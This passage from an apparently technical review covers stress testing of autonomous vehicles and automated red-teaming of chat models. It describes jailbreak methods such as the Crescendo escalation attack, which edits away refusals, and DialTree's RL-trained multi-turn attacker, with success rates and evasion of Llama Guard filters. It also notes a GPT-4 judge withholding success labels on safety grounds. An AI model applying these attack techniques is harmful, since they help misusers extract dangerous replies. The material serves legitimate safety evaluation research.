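Another limit of the first crosswalk experiment is that it trained a separate network for every starting condition. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) trains a single network over a range of starting conditions. Five numbers describe each condition: the pedestrian's position in two directions, the car's distance from the crosswalk, and the speeds of the car and the pedestrian. For example, the car may begin anywhere from about 26 to 44 metres away, and the pedestrian may be standing still or walking at up to 2 metres a second.

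They use a *recurrent* neural network, which carries a summary of past inputs from one step to the next. At each step, it receives the tester's previous action and the starting conditions. These inputs replace the simulator's hidden state, much as the list of seeds did in the aircraft studies, so the network no longer needs access to the simulator's internal variables.

Koren and Kochenderfer divided each of the five ranges in two, which gives 32 cells, and ran the older methods from the centre of each cell. Tree search found collisions from 21 of the centres, the older type of network from 29, recurrent networks trained separately for each centre from 30, and the single general network from 25. When they sampled starts throughout each cell and kept the best result, the general network found a collision in all 32 cells. This second comparison favours the general network, because it could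 try several starts per cell, and a collision from one start does not imply a collision from every start in that cell.

The general network's collisions also scored better, averaging −148 from the centres, against −193 for tree search and about −230 for the two kinds of separately trained network. (The step reward here is $-M$, which still does not rank runs exactly by likelihood.) The best collision began away from the centres, where the older methods did not search. A finer grid would have helped them, but even three cells per range would require 243 separate networks.

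### From a cheap simulator to an expensive one

A crosswalk simulator that moves a few points across a plane takes little compute, so a tester can run it for hundreds of thousands of steps. Simulators that reproduce a car's cameras, laser scanners and full driving software are much slower. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) therefore find a collision in a fast simulator first and use it to guide the search in the slow one.

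The method adapts the *backward algorithm*, which trains a policy from a single demonstration of success, in this case the collision found in the low-fidelity simulator. Training in the high-fidelity simulator begins ten steps before the end of that trajectory, where the car and pedestrian are already close and the tester has little left to learn. Once the tester finds a collision from there, the starting point moves back four steps. The policy already handles the later part of the run, so each move adds only a few steps to learn. Because the tester keeps varying its actions, it can also depart from the demonstration and improve on it.

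Some collisions in the low-fidelity simulator happen only because it is inaccurate. To reject these, Koren and colleagues limit the training at each starting point. If training reaches the limit, the starting point moves back anyway, and after five such moves in a row without a collision, they reject the demonstration. Runs that start near the end of a trajectory are short, so rejecting many of these demonstrations takes little compute.

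They tested the method on simulators that differ in known ways.

| What the cheap simulator simplifies | Steps in the cheap simulator | Steps in the expensive one, new network | Steps in the expensive one, network carried over | Steps with direct search in the expensive one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps five times as long | 25,600 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 44,800 |
| State rounded to one decimal place | 57,200 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 46,800 |
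| No smoothing of sensor readings | 112,000 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 44,800 |
| No simulated laser scanner | 100,000 | 6,330 | not possible | 135,000 |

The method used between 4.7 and 44.1 per cent of the steps that direct search needed in the detailed simulator. With a new network, the total number of steps across both simulators was lower only in the last case, so in the other three the saving depends on how much less computation a step in the simple simulator takes. Koren and colleagues also ran the method on DriveSim, Nvidia's detailed commercial simulator. After 265,450 steps in the simple simulator, it found a collision in 4,060 steps on DriveSim, which took ten hours. At that pace, the roughly 45,000 steps that direct search took in three of the four comparisons would take more than four days. The trial still used the simple car from the crosswalk, so it shows that the method can run on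 such a simulator, but not how well it works against better driving software.

Carrying over the trained network usually saved the most time, but in some trials not in the table, the carried-over network found no collision where a new network did. Koren and colleagues suspect that it had already settled on a narrow range of actions and explored too little. The method can also miss failures that have no counterpart in the low-fidelity simulator. Koren and colleagues accept this because they want to find a likely and instructive failure, but they warn that the same bias could be a critical flaw when estimating the total failure probability.

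### Failures of perception

In the crosswalk experiments, sensor errors matter only if they lead to a crash. In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) look for an earlier failure, in which the car's software is badly wrong about the vehicles around it. They disturb the output of a lidar, a laser scanner that records the car's surroundings as a cloud of points. One program detects vehicles in each cloud, a second links the detections over time into tracks, and a third predicts where each vehicle will go. A failure is a lost track, a position error of more than 2 metres, or a prediction that ends more than 15 metres from the vehicle's actual position.

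Detection works on single scans, but tracking and prediction depend on a history of them. A disturbance in one scan changes how the system interprets the next, and its effect may appear only later, so timing matters. To produce a wrong prediction, the tester has to distort a vehicle's apparent movement but leave enough points for the system to track it, because the system can't predict the movement of a vehicle that has vanished from its scans.

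In one example from Delecki and colleagues, the tester can remove lidar points from a vehicle that is turning left. The nominal model removes each point independently with probability 0.1. Removing a given point is therefore one-ninth as likely as keeping it, so the most likely failure is the one that removes the fewest points. Their tree search, which chooses random seeds as in the aircraft studies, removed no points in the first two scans and 15 from the front of the vehicle in the third. The detected heading turned by almost 180 degrees, and the system predicted that the vehicle would drive off in the opposite direction. For comparison, they ran an adversarial attack that treats each scan separately and removes the points the detector relies on most. It removed 112 points across all the scans, and the system never detected the vehicle.

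The 15-point failure is the more likely of the two under the model, but it is not a typical disturbance. With 100 points on a vehicle, an ordinary draw removes about ten of them and has less than one chance in 30,000 of removing none. Two scans without any loss are therefore very unusual, even though losing no points is the most probable single outcome for each scan. The search finds the smallest disturbance that causes a failure. This is useful for locating a weakness but is a poor guide to what bad weather usually does.

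Delecki and colleagues then applied a physical model of rain to 123 driving scenes recorded in clear weather. In heavy rain, tree search found a failure of either kind in 51 per cent of scenes and random search in 25 per cent. In lighter rain the figures were 32 and 22 per cent. The scan-by-scan attack reached 69 per cent by removing far more of the points on particular vehicles. All of these were tracking failures, because the track always broke before a wrong prediction could develop.

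They therefore ran another search that counted only prediction failures. Tree search found them in 29 per cent of scenes and random search in 22 per cent, while the scan-by-scan attack found none. The advantage over random search is modest, and tree search took 90 minutes a scene instead of 60. But the failures it found were more likely, and needed about nine observations of the vehicle instead of about sixteen. In one of them, rain makes a car that is accelerating straight ahead appear to turn into the test car's path. A real car might brake hard, but these scenes are recordings, so the test car cannot react and the experiment shows only the mistaken prediction.

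### A commercial truck planner

All the driving programs so far are simple or come from research. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests the planning software of Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck, and the tester adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The expected error grows with distance, and at 50 metres its standard deviation along the road is 2 metres.

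Random simulation produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, while a standard research driving model failed in 40 per cent of its random runs. Zero failures in 2,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 670, at 95 per cent confidence. After 1,000 training runs, the stress-testing policy caused a collision in 94.6 per cent of 300 new runs. When Warner and colleagues moved the cut-in 5 metres closer or farther away, the policy caused a collision in all 100 runs at each distance. As in the aircraft studies, these percentages are not failure rates.

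The same study gives reason to doubt that stress testing finds the most likely failure. Warner and colleagues also trained a generative model to sample a varied set of failures. It caused collisions in only about 3 per cent of its runs, at a computing cost of 52 cents each, against 2.3 cents for stress testing. But its collisions had a higher average log density, −1,491 against −2,870 for stress testing. Each figure is a sum of terms up to the moment of impact, so runs of different lengths are not strictly comparable. Even so, Warner and colleagues conclude that the sampled failures are more likely and more diverse, and that stress testing tends to settle on a single pattern.

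The penalty for a run without a collision may explain part of this. In theory, its size stops mattering once it is large enough. In trials of 300 runs, raising the penalty from 1,000 to 10,000 increased the share of collisions from 72 to 96 per cent, but the average log density fell from −2,124 to −5,360. The policy chooses its actions partly at random, so there is always some chance that it won't cause a collision. A heavier penalty favours reducing that chance by adding more noise than a crash needs. The policy also learned errors that served no purpose. A collision required the other vehicle to appear too far left, yet the tester first shifted its apparent position to the right. Any such shift lowers the likelihood, so a fully trained tester should have dropped it.

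Warner and colleagues did not measure a real sensor's errors. They treat their noise model as an upper limit and argue that a truck whose sensors stay within it should be at least as safe as the simulations suggest. But the model draws the error at each step independently, so a vehicle is extremely unlikely to appear too far left for many steps in a row. A badly calibrated sensor could produce that error all the time, even if each reading were well within the limit.

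## The case for finding the most effective attack on a chat model

At the crosswalk, nobody chooses the pedestrian's path to cause a crash, so it matters how often such a path occurs. Someone who wants a chat model's help with a crime chooses every message they send, so it is no protection that ordinary users almost never write such messages. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) also point out in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* that users post working attacks on social media and other websites, so a conversation that nobody would have had by chance can become common. On this view, testers should measure how reliably a determined attacker gets a harmful reply, regardless of how probable the conversation is in ordinary use.

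In the chat version of the three-step example, the most likely failure and the most effective attack are different. In ordinary use, the most common failure is oou, with probability 0.081 × 0.2 = 0.0162, compared with 0.009 × 0.9 = 0.0081 for ouu. But a misuser who can choose the messages will choose ouu, because it succeeds 90% of the time, while oou succeeds 20% of the time. A developer who fixed only the most common failure would therefore leave the misuser's best attack unfixed.

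To state the goal exactly, let the reward be 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, without discounting, and let the conversation end at the first success. An attacker with policy $\pi$ who pursues a harmful goal $g$ then succeeds with probability $V^{\pi}(s_0^g)$, the value of the starting state. The average over a distribution $D$ of goals is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim D}\left[V^{\pi}(s_0^g)\right]$$

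The *attack success rate*, the share of goals on which an attack succeeds, estimates $J(\pi)$. The goal of the search is to find the policy that maximizes $J(\pi)$. Any attack that testers try gives only a lower limit on that maximum, so a low rate may mean that the target is safe or that the attack is poor.

The argument applies mainly to misuse. Some of the behaviours that Jao and Lampinen audit, such as flattering agreement with a delusion, can harm users who aren't trying to attack the model, and for these users it matters how often such conversations occur. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) address both concerns by using varied test questions for coverage and difficult ones to model hostile users.

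### How the chat problem differs from the driving problem

| Part | Driving | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| State | Positions and velocities, or the list of earlier choices if the simulator hides its state | The attacker's goal and the transcript |
| Action | A few numbers, such as accelerations and sensor errors | A message |
| Transition | The action fixes the next state | The target samples a reply |
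| Reward | Log-likelihood at each step, and a penalty for missing a failure | A judge's score of the reply |
| Going back | Restore the simulator or replay the earlier choices | Send the saved transcript with a new last message |

A conversation is easy to branch because the attacker can resume a saved transcript at any point. According to Jao and Lampinen, an attacker that abandons a branch and returns to an earlier message is implicitly estimating that branch's value, even if it never calculates it.

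Because the target's replies are random, an attacker needs many replies to each branch to compare them. One run of the crosswalk simulation is enough to prove that a series of disturbances causes a collision, but one harmful reply in a conversation proves only that the target can produce one. An attacker that tries oou and ouu once each might see both succeed, and could not tell that one works far more often than the other.

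Messages also have no natural distance between them. In a driving simulation, a tester can halve a pedestrian's acceleration and expect a similar path. Changing one word of a message can turn it into a different request, while a complete rewording may leave the request unchanged. Researchers can measure distance with *sentence embeddings*, lists of numbers that a language model computes so that texts of similar meaning lie close together, but the target may still respond differently to messages with similar embeddings.

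A refusal also has no miss distance. Two refusals can read the same even if the target was much closer to complying in one case. A judge that gives a probability instead of a verdict partly solves this problem. Belaire and colleagues take the probability that a reply is unsafe, according to the safety classifier Llama Guard, and subtract the same measure for the attacker's message. The reward is therefore highest when a harmless-looking message gets a harmful reply. Such messages are harder for a filter to catch, though the subtracted term does not measure how often a real user would write them.

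Researchers also differ on how to score a whole conversation. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *MJ*, add up the judge's scores over all the turns, whereas Jao and Lampinen take the highest. Three replies scored 0.5 each have a higher sum than replies scored 0, 0 and 1, but a lower maximum. The maximum is the better measure for a misuser who needs one complete answer.

### Attackers that send a single message

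Perez and colleagues tested a chatbot built on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher model. They used another Gopher model as the attacker and a smaller model to classify the chatbot's replies as offensive or not. Before any training for the task, the attacker wrote half a million opening questions, of which 3.7 per cent drew an offensive reply. They then used reinforcement learning to train the attacker to maximise the expected offensiveness of the reply. With their most aggressive setting, more than 40 per cent of the attacker's questions drew an offensive reply, but 78 per cent of all its questions contained the same word.

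The name for this is *mode collapse*, and it follows from the objective. If prompt $x$ succeeds with probability $\rho(x)$, the attacker's expected reward is $\sum_x \pi(x)\rho(x)$. That sum is largest when all the probability goes to the best prompt, so an attacker that repeats itself has solved the problem correctly. Perez and colleagues expected this and added a penalty on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far the attacker's distribution over prompts has moved from that of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If the penalty has weight $\beta$, the best policy is

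$$\pi^{*}(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{\rho(x)/\beta}$$

If two prompts are equally likely under the reference model and succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, an attacker with $\beta = 0.1$ sends the better one 2.7 times as often as the other. With $\beta = 0.01$, the ratio is 22,000, so the attacker almost never sends the second prompt. A larger $\beta$ preserves variety by keeping the attacker close to the reference model, which may be bad at attacking.

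Mode collapse doesn't matter to a misuser, who needs only one working attack, but it matters to developers, who could repair that one weakness and still know nothing about the others. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds to the attacker's reward a diversity term that grows with the distances between the target's embeddings of the prompts in a batch. The target was GPT-2-xl, an older model that continues a text. It produced toxic text less than 1 per cent of the time without a prompt and 31 per cent with the attacker's prompts. Without the diversity term, the attacker wrote prompts made up almost entirely of two words, and none of these prompts produced toxic text. So an attacker can also collapse onto prompts that don't work, and rewarding variety can help it find ones that do.

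A batch can be varied and still repeat the batch before it. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, compare each prompt with every prompt that the attacker has written during training. For a prompt $x$ and reply $y$, their attacker maximises the average of

$$R(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)} - \lambda_E \ln \pi(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)$$

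$R(y)$ is the toxicity of the reply, and the second term is the KL penalty. The third is an entropy bonus, which rewards the attacker for being unpredictable. The $B_i$ are two novelty rewards, one for using different word sequences from earlier prompts and one for a different meaning, measured by sentence embeddings. Hong and colleagues add these novelty rewards, which shrink each time the attacker repeats itself, because an attacker can be unpredictable while still choosing among a few old prompts.

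Against a small GPT-2 model, the new attacker drew about as many toxic replies as one trained on the reward and KL penalty alone, and its prompts were more varied. Against models trained to follow instructions, it drew more toxic replies and its prompts were again more varied. The gain in variety is partly to be expected, because Hong and colleagues measure variety in much the same way as they reward it. The extra exploration did not make the attacker less effective, which is the more informative result. Corso and colleagues use the same remedy in driving simulation, where they add a bonus for new kinds of crash.

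All of these attackers send one prompt, receive one reply and stop. Such a problem is a *contextual bandit*, in which an agent sees a situation, chooses once and collects a reward. With no later state, the second term of the value recursion vanishes and leaves

$$V^{*}(s) = \max_x \mathbb{E}[r \mid s, x]$$

An attacker of this kind has nothing to plan for, and Belaire and colleagues criticise earlier reinforcement-learning attackers for this. *RedRFT* (2025) models the same task as a full Markov decision process in which each token of the prompt is an action. That is accurate too, since the first words of a prompt set up the later ones. But the target replies only after the last token, so the attacker learns nothing about the target while writing the prompt.

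Perez and colleagues also ran longer conversations between the attacker and the chatbot, and found that offensive replies made further offensive replies more likely. A bandit formulation leaves out this effect of one reply on later ones.

### Escalation attacks

Russinovich and colleagues designed the Crescendo attack by hand to exploit this dependence. It moves towards the harmful goal by building on what the target has already written, and no single message needs to look like an attack. They attribute its success to the tendency of language models to continue patterns and to give weight to recent text, especially text the model itself wrote.

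Crescendo is a policy in the decision-process sense, because its next message depends on the transcript. After a refusal, the attacker edits the last message and sends it again, or starts a new conversation if the chat service does not allow editing. Editing removes the refusal from the transcript, so the target's input no longer shows that it just refused a similar request.

Russinovich and colleagues first carried out the attack by hand, trying ten tasks on each of seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. With at most four attempts per task, they succeeded in 69 of the 70 cases. They then automated the attack with a language model that writes the messages and receives feedback on whether the target refused and how good its reply was.

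People wrote Crescendo's strategy, however, and the attacker doesn't learn from one conversation how to conduct the next, so Park and colleagues class it as a training-free attack. Crescendo steps back after a refusal, which crudely treats the state as having low value, but it has no learned estimate of value for the many states in which the target has neither refused nor done any harm. In the three-step example, nothing in the conversation shows the attacker after two messages that u followed by o can no longer succeed. An attacker could learn this only from the outcomes of earlier conversations.

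### DialTree

DialTree, from *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025), uses such outcomes to train an attacker on whole conversations of up to five turns. The attacker's state is the goal and everything written so far. Its action is a passage of private reasoning and a message. The target sees only the messages and its own replies.

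The attacker is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Such models usually refuse to write attacks, so Guo and colleagues first trained it to imitate 397 example conversations. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 500 harmful goals, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model as the target.

For each goal, the attacker grows a tree. It writes four different messages at the first turn, sends each to the target, and writes four more after each reply unless the attack has succeeded. Without pruning, five turns would produce up to 4⁵ = 1,024 conversations. Guo and colleagues discard malformed outputs and off-topic messages, then keep at most 32 branches per turn, chosen at random. With this cap, a tree requires at most 4 + 16 + 64 + 128 + 128 = 340 replies. The topic filter mainly rejects messages that contradict the goal, so a harmless opening can pass. The pruning does not estimate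 which branches are promising, whereas the tree search in the aircraft studies returned most often to the seeds with the best results.

Each surviving conversation $\tau$ receives the reward

$$R(\tau) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the judge scores any reply above } 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The judge during training is HarmAug-Guard, a small safety classifier. The reward contains no likelihood term, and it gives nothing for coming close. Guo and colleagues maximise

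$$\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the attacker, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ starts out as the attacker that the imitation stage produced, and $\beta$ is only 0.001. Since the reference is itself an attacker, the KL term does not favour messages that ordinary users would write.

The learning method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), compares up to 32 conversations about the same goal. The *advantage* of conversation $i$ is

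$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If 8 of the 32 succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens the attacker wrote in successful conversations and lowers the probability of those it wrote in failed ones. Each update limits how much any probability can change. If all 32 succeed or all fail, the group gives no training signal. Every message in a conversation receives the same advantage, whether or not it contributed to the outcome. Park and colleagues try to correct this by giving each turn its own credit.

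Under this scheme, the attacker gradually forgot to use the fixed labels that must mark its reasoning and its message. About 60 per cent of early conversations failed, and penalising them in training also penalised the labels they contained. Eventually, over 70 per cent of the attacker's outputs were invalid. Guo and colleagues solved the problem by excluding the labels from the update whenever the advantage is negative.

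They tested the attacker on 200 new goals from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, against twelve models released in 2025 or earlier. The attacker had one conversation of at most five turns per goal and did not use the tree. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as success. The table gives success rates in per cent for six of the targets and the average for all twelve.

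| Target | Imitation only | DialTree | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.5 | 86 | 48 |
| o3-mini | 22 | 86.5 | 54.5 |
| Grok 4 | 7.5 | 75 | 30.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.5 | 71 | 26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.5 | 89.5 | 50 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 3 | 53.5 | 32 |
| Average of all twelve | 37.0 | 81.5 | 37.3 |

A low success rate for one attack is weak evidence that a model is safe. Against Claude Sonnet 4, PAIR, a method that refines a single prompt over many rounds, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the goals. A tester who had tried no other attack might have called the model safe.

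The attacker trained only by imitation already matched the best earlier method on average, so reinforcement learning accounts for nearly all of DialTree's lead. In a smaller version of the experiment, Guo and colleagues compared training with and without branching on ten of the targets. Imitation alone averaged 43.9 per cent, reinforcement learning on unbranched conversations averaged 68.8 per cent, and reinforcement learning with the tree averaged 77.3 per cent. Pruning the tree with format and topic filters mattered more than branching itself. On three targets, branching without these filters averaged 51 per cent, slightly below imitation alone.

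The tree's contribution is uncertain because results vary between training runs. Over five runs, the standard deviation was between 3 and 11 percentage points on each of five proprietary targets, and the average against Grok 4 was 90 per cent, well above the 75 per cent in the main results. Guo and colleagues do not report this spread for the comparison with and without branching. The eight or nine points attributed to branching could therefore be partly luck, but the much larger gain over imitation is very unlikely to be.

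An attacker trained against one small model also works against much larger ones, which is the most important result for the argument about misuse. On ten of the targets it needed fewer than three messages per goal on average, while PAIR needed about 40. This count excludes training, which could take up to 1.7 million replies (500 goals, ten passes, and 340 replies per goal in each pass), but those replies come from a small model that a misuser could run privately. Guo and colleagues note that companies may block customers who repeatedly trigger safety rules, and an attacker trained in advance gives them few chances to do so.

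### What a success rate measures

All of these comparisons rest on attack success rates, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often compare rates that measure different things. A success rate estimates a probability that depends on what counts as success, which goals the testers choose, what the attacker may do, and how the testers combine several tries into one result. If two studies differ on any of these, comparing their rates is like comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another, however large the samples are. Park and colleagues, for example, report average rates of about 98 per cent, but with different targets, goals and counting rules from DialTree's.

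The judge is the weakest part of the measurement. An attack succeeds as soon as any reply passes, so every reply is another chance for the judge to report a false success. If its errors are independent, a judge that wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless replies has about a 10 per cent chance of reporting a false success in a five-turn conversation, and about a 40 per cent chance over five such conversations. The judge can also miss real successes. Russinovich and colleagues found that GPT-4, used as the judge, sometimes wrote that the target had completed a task but did not label it a success, and cited its own safety rules as the reason. They added a second judge to review the first one's reasoning.

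An attacker can also learn to exploit the judge. Casper and colleagues trained an attacker to make GPT-3 produce false statements. One of the judges they used was a classifier trained on an existing set of true and false claims. The attacker learned to produce toxic nonsense that the classifier reliably marked as false. A classifier trained on 20,000 of GPT-3's own statements, which people had labelled as true, false or neither, worked better.

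Guo and colleagues reduce this risk by using a different judge for the final test. They also compared GPT-4o's scores with those of three of the researchers on 132 replies and found substantial agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). However, another of their experiments raises doubt about GPT-4o's scores. They added a safety filter, Llama Guard 3, to one target and counted only attacks in which the filter passed both the message and the reply. The success rate fell only from 81.5 to 76.5 per cent, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the attack can get past filters. But this also means that for about three-quarters of the goals, GPT-4o gave the worst possible score to a reply that Llama Guard classified as safe, so one of the two must be wrong each time. It may well be Llama Guard, which missed a quarter of the openly harmful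 requests in HarmBench, but the success rate alone doesn't show which.

The length of the conversation also affects the success rate. DialTree's rate rose as Guo and colleagues increased the limit from one turn to five, then fell slightly at seven. In the five-turn conversations, 26 per cent of first replies received the top score, compared with 60 per cent of fourth replies. Later turns may succeed more often because the attacker has used earlier turns to prepare for them, or because it has had more chances. Guo and colleagues also cut off most targets' replies at 150 tokens, roughly a hundred words. A top score for such a short reply shows that the target complied, but the reply may not contain enough to help someone misusing the model.

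DialTree's lead over X-Teaming, the best earlier method on average, shrinks when both get more tries. On four targets, DialTree succeeded on 85 per cent of goals in one try and 99.5 per cent within five. X-Teaming rose from 45 to 79 per cent, so the gap fell from 40 points to about 20. If every goal had been equally hard for X-Teaming, five independent tries would have taken it to 95 per cent. It reached only 79 per cent because some goals are much harder than others, and extra tries help little on goals where the attack almost never works.

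Two targets can therefore have the same one-try rate and differ greatly under repeated attack. Suppose an attack on one target always works for half the goals and never for the rest, while on another it works half the time for every goal. Both targets have a success rate of 50 per cent after one try, but after five tries the first is still at 50 per cent and the second is at 97 per cent. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied a model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its replies are. Except at the highest temperatures, the average one-try rate barely moved, but the success probabilities of individual prompts became much more spread out.

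An attacker who can freely open new conversations gets many tries, so the five-try rate describes that threat better than the one-try rate. For DialTree against Claude Sonnet 4, the five-try rate is 96.5 per cent and the one-try rate is 71 per cent. A company that blocks accounts after the first failed attack can expect a rate closer to the one-try rate.

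## The case for sampling failures in proportion to their probability

A regulator who must decide whether to allow a fleet of driverless cars on the road wants to know how often they will crash. The most likely crash does not settle this, since the less likely ones may add up to more, and the most effective attack measures only what an adversary can achieve. A company that serves a chat model to millions of people has the same question about its ordinary users. On the third view, a search should therefore recover the whole distribution of failures: the total probability $\mu$ that the system fails, and the share of each failing trajectory in that total. If $p(\tau)$ is the probability of trajectory $\tau$ under the nominal model, then

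$$\mu = \sum_{\tau \text{ fails}} p(\tau), \qquad f(\tau) = \begin{cases} p(\tau)/\mu & \text{if } \tau \text{ fails} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the chat version of the three-step example, $\mu$ is 0.0248. The sequence oou makes up 65.3 per cent of failures, ouu 32.7 per cent and uuu 2.0 per cent. A developer who fixed only oou would remove about two-thirds of the failures that ordinary users encounter.

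Random simulation eventually recovers both quantities, but it can take many runs. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) puts the number at about $1/(\mu\epsilon^2)$ for a relative error of $\epsilon$. In the example, a tester sees one failure in about 40 conversations and needs about 4,000 conversations to estimate $\mu$ to within 10 per cent. If $\mu$ were one in a billion, the same precision would take a hundred billion runs.

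### The ideal tester

A tester can save runs by steering towards failure, but it has to steer so that the failures still occur in the right proportions. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, derive how to do this. As before, let $V(s)$ be the chance of failing from state $s$ under the nominal model. The ideal tester chooses disturbance $x_t$ with probability

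$$\pi^{*}(x_t \mid s_t) = \frac{p(x_t \mid s_t)\, V(s_{t+1})}{V(s_t)}$$

Each disturbance keeps its ordinary probability, scaled by how much it raises or lowers the chance of failing. These probabilities add up to 1 because $V(s_t)$ is the average of $V(s_{t+1})$ over ordinary disturbances. The probability of a whole run is the product over its steps, and in that product each $V(s_{t+1})$ cancels against the denominator of the next step. Only the first and last values survive:

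$$\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi^{*}(x_t \mid s_t) = \frac{V(s_T)}{V(s_0)} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t)$$

A safe run has $V(s_T) = 0$, so the ideal tester never produces one. A failing run has $V(s_T) = 1$, and $V(s_0) = \mu$, so the tester produces it with probability $p(\tau)/\mu$, which is its probability under $f$. In the driving version of the example, all of the tester's runs fail, and 89 per cent of them are oou.

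The proof assumes that only the disturbances are random. In a conversation the target's reply is random too, so the tester has to replace $V(s_{t+1})$ with its average over the possible replies. In the chat version, the probability that the ideal tester opens with an ordinary message is $0.9 \times 0.027 / 0.0248$, or 98 per cent. After an ordinary opening, the odds that its second message is ordinary rather than unusual are 0.9 × 0.02 to 0.1 × 0.09, or 2 to 1. Its third message is always unusual, because only an unusual third message can produce a failure. If it opens with an unusual message, its next two messages must also be unusual.

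This tester sends the three sequences in the proportions in which they occur among failures. But it doesn't control the target's last reply, so only 43 per cent of its conversations fail. The sequence ouu also succeeds far more often than oou once sent, so it makes up about 68 per cent of the failures the tester finds, twice its true share.

### Importance weights

*Importance sampling* corrects for this. The tester draws runs from a *proposal* $q$, which produces failures more often than the nominal model does, and gives each run a weight equal to its ordinary probability divided by its probability under the proposal. With $N$ runs, the estimate is

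$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(\tau_i)\,\mathbb{1}\{\tau_i \text{ fails}\}, \qquad w(\tau) = \prod_{t} \frac{p(x_t \mid s_t)}{q(x_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Only the tester's choices appear in the weight. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer show that every other term cancels, since the system under test behaves the same way whoever chooses the disturbances. A tester of a chat model therefore doesn't need to know how probable each reply was.

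With the ideal tester as the proposal, the weights recover the total:

| Sequence | Ordinary probability | Ideal tester's probability | Weight | Chance of failure | Product of the last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oou | 0.081 | 0.653 | 0.124 | 0.2 | 0.0162 |
| ouu | 0.009 | 0.327 | 0.0276 | 0.9 | 0.0081 |
| uuu | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.0496 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| Total | 0.091 | 1 | | | 0.0248 |

The tester now needs about 270 conversations instead of 4,000 for an error of 10 per cent. In the driving version, a single run would be enough, because every run fails and has the same weight, 0.091.

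The ideal tester needs $V$ in every state, including the starting state, where $V$ is the quantity to be estimated. Practical methods therefore approximate $V$ and use the weights to correct the result.

### Estimating how often a car crashes

O'Kelly and colleagues apply importance sampling to a simulated stretch of motorway with six vehicles. For their nominal model, they trained neural networks on recorded traffic to imitate human drivers. They argue that estimating a probability also avoids disputes about blame. If a car runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck, engineers may never agree on whether it drove correctly, but they can still ask how often such a situation arises. Corso, Du and colleagues handle unavoidable crashes differently, by building safe-driving rules into the reward. The probability estimate is only as good as the traffic model behind it.

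The proposal makes all its choices at the start of each run, not sequentially. It sets the vehicles' positions, directions and speeds, along with 404 numbers in the network that drives the other cars. O'Kelly and colleagues find a good proposal with the *cross-entropy method*. They draw a batch of runs, keep the most dangerous 1 per cent, refit the proposal to those runs with importance weights, and repeat. The resulting proposal boxes in the tested car and speeds up the vehicles behind it by 20 per cent.

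For a car that steers by laser scanner, 100,000 runs sampled from this proposal gave an estimated probability of 19.8 per million for a very near miss or crash, with a standard error of 8.9. The same number of plain simulation runs gave 20 ± 14 per million. But learning the proposal took another 500,000 runs, and using all 600,000 for plain simulation would have lowered its standard error to about 5 per million. The comparison was more favourable to importance sampling for a car that steers by camera, where learning the proposal took only 20,000 runs. Importance sampling gave 5.9 ± 1.8 per 100,000 from 50,000 runs, compared with 11.3 ± 4.6 for plain simulation.

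Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer instead compute $V$ directly. In their scenario, the tested car turns left onto a road while another car approaches. The tester can make the other car speed up, slow down, switch its turn signal or change its mind about turning. They round positions and speeds to 15 values each, which gives 900 states per car, and use *dynamic programming* to work backwards from collisions to calculate the chance of failure in every earlier state. The tester built from these values caused a collision in 16.7 per cent of runs, compared with 0.8 per cent in random simulation.

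With four other cars, there are too many combined states for this. Corso and colleagues therefore solve the problem separately for each pairing of the tested car with one other car, and train a network to combine the four solutions. They also let only one of the other cars deviate at each step, which cuts the number of possible disturbances from 2,401 to 28 but rules out failures that need two cars to deviate at once. Collisions rose from 0.11 to 22.2 per cent of runs. In one collision, a car signals a turn but drives straight on, and the tested car pulls out in front of it.

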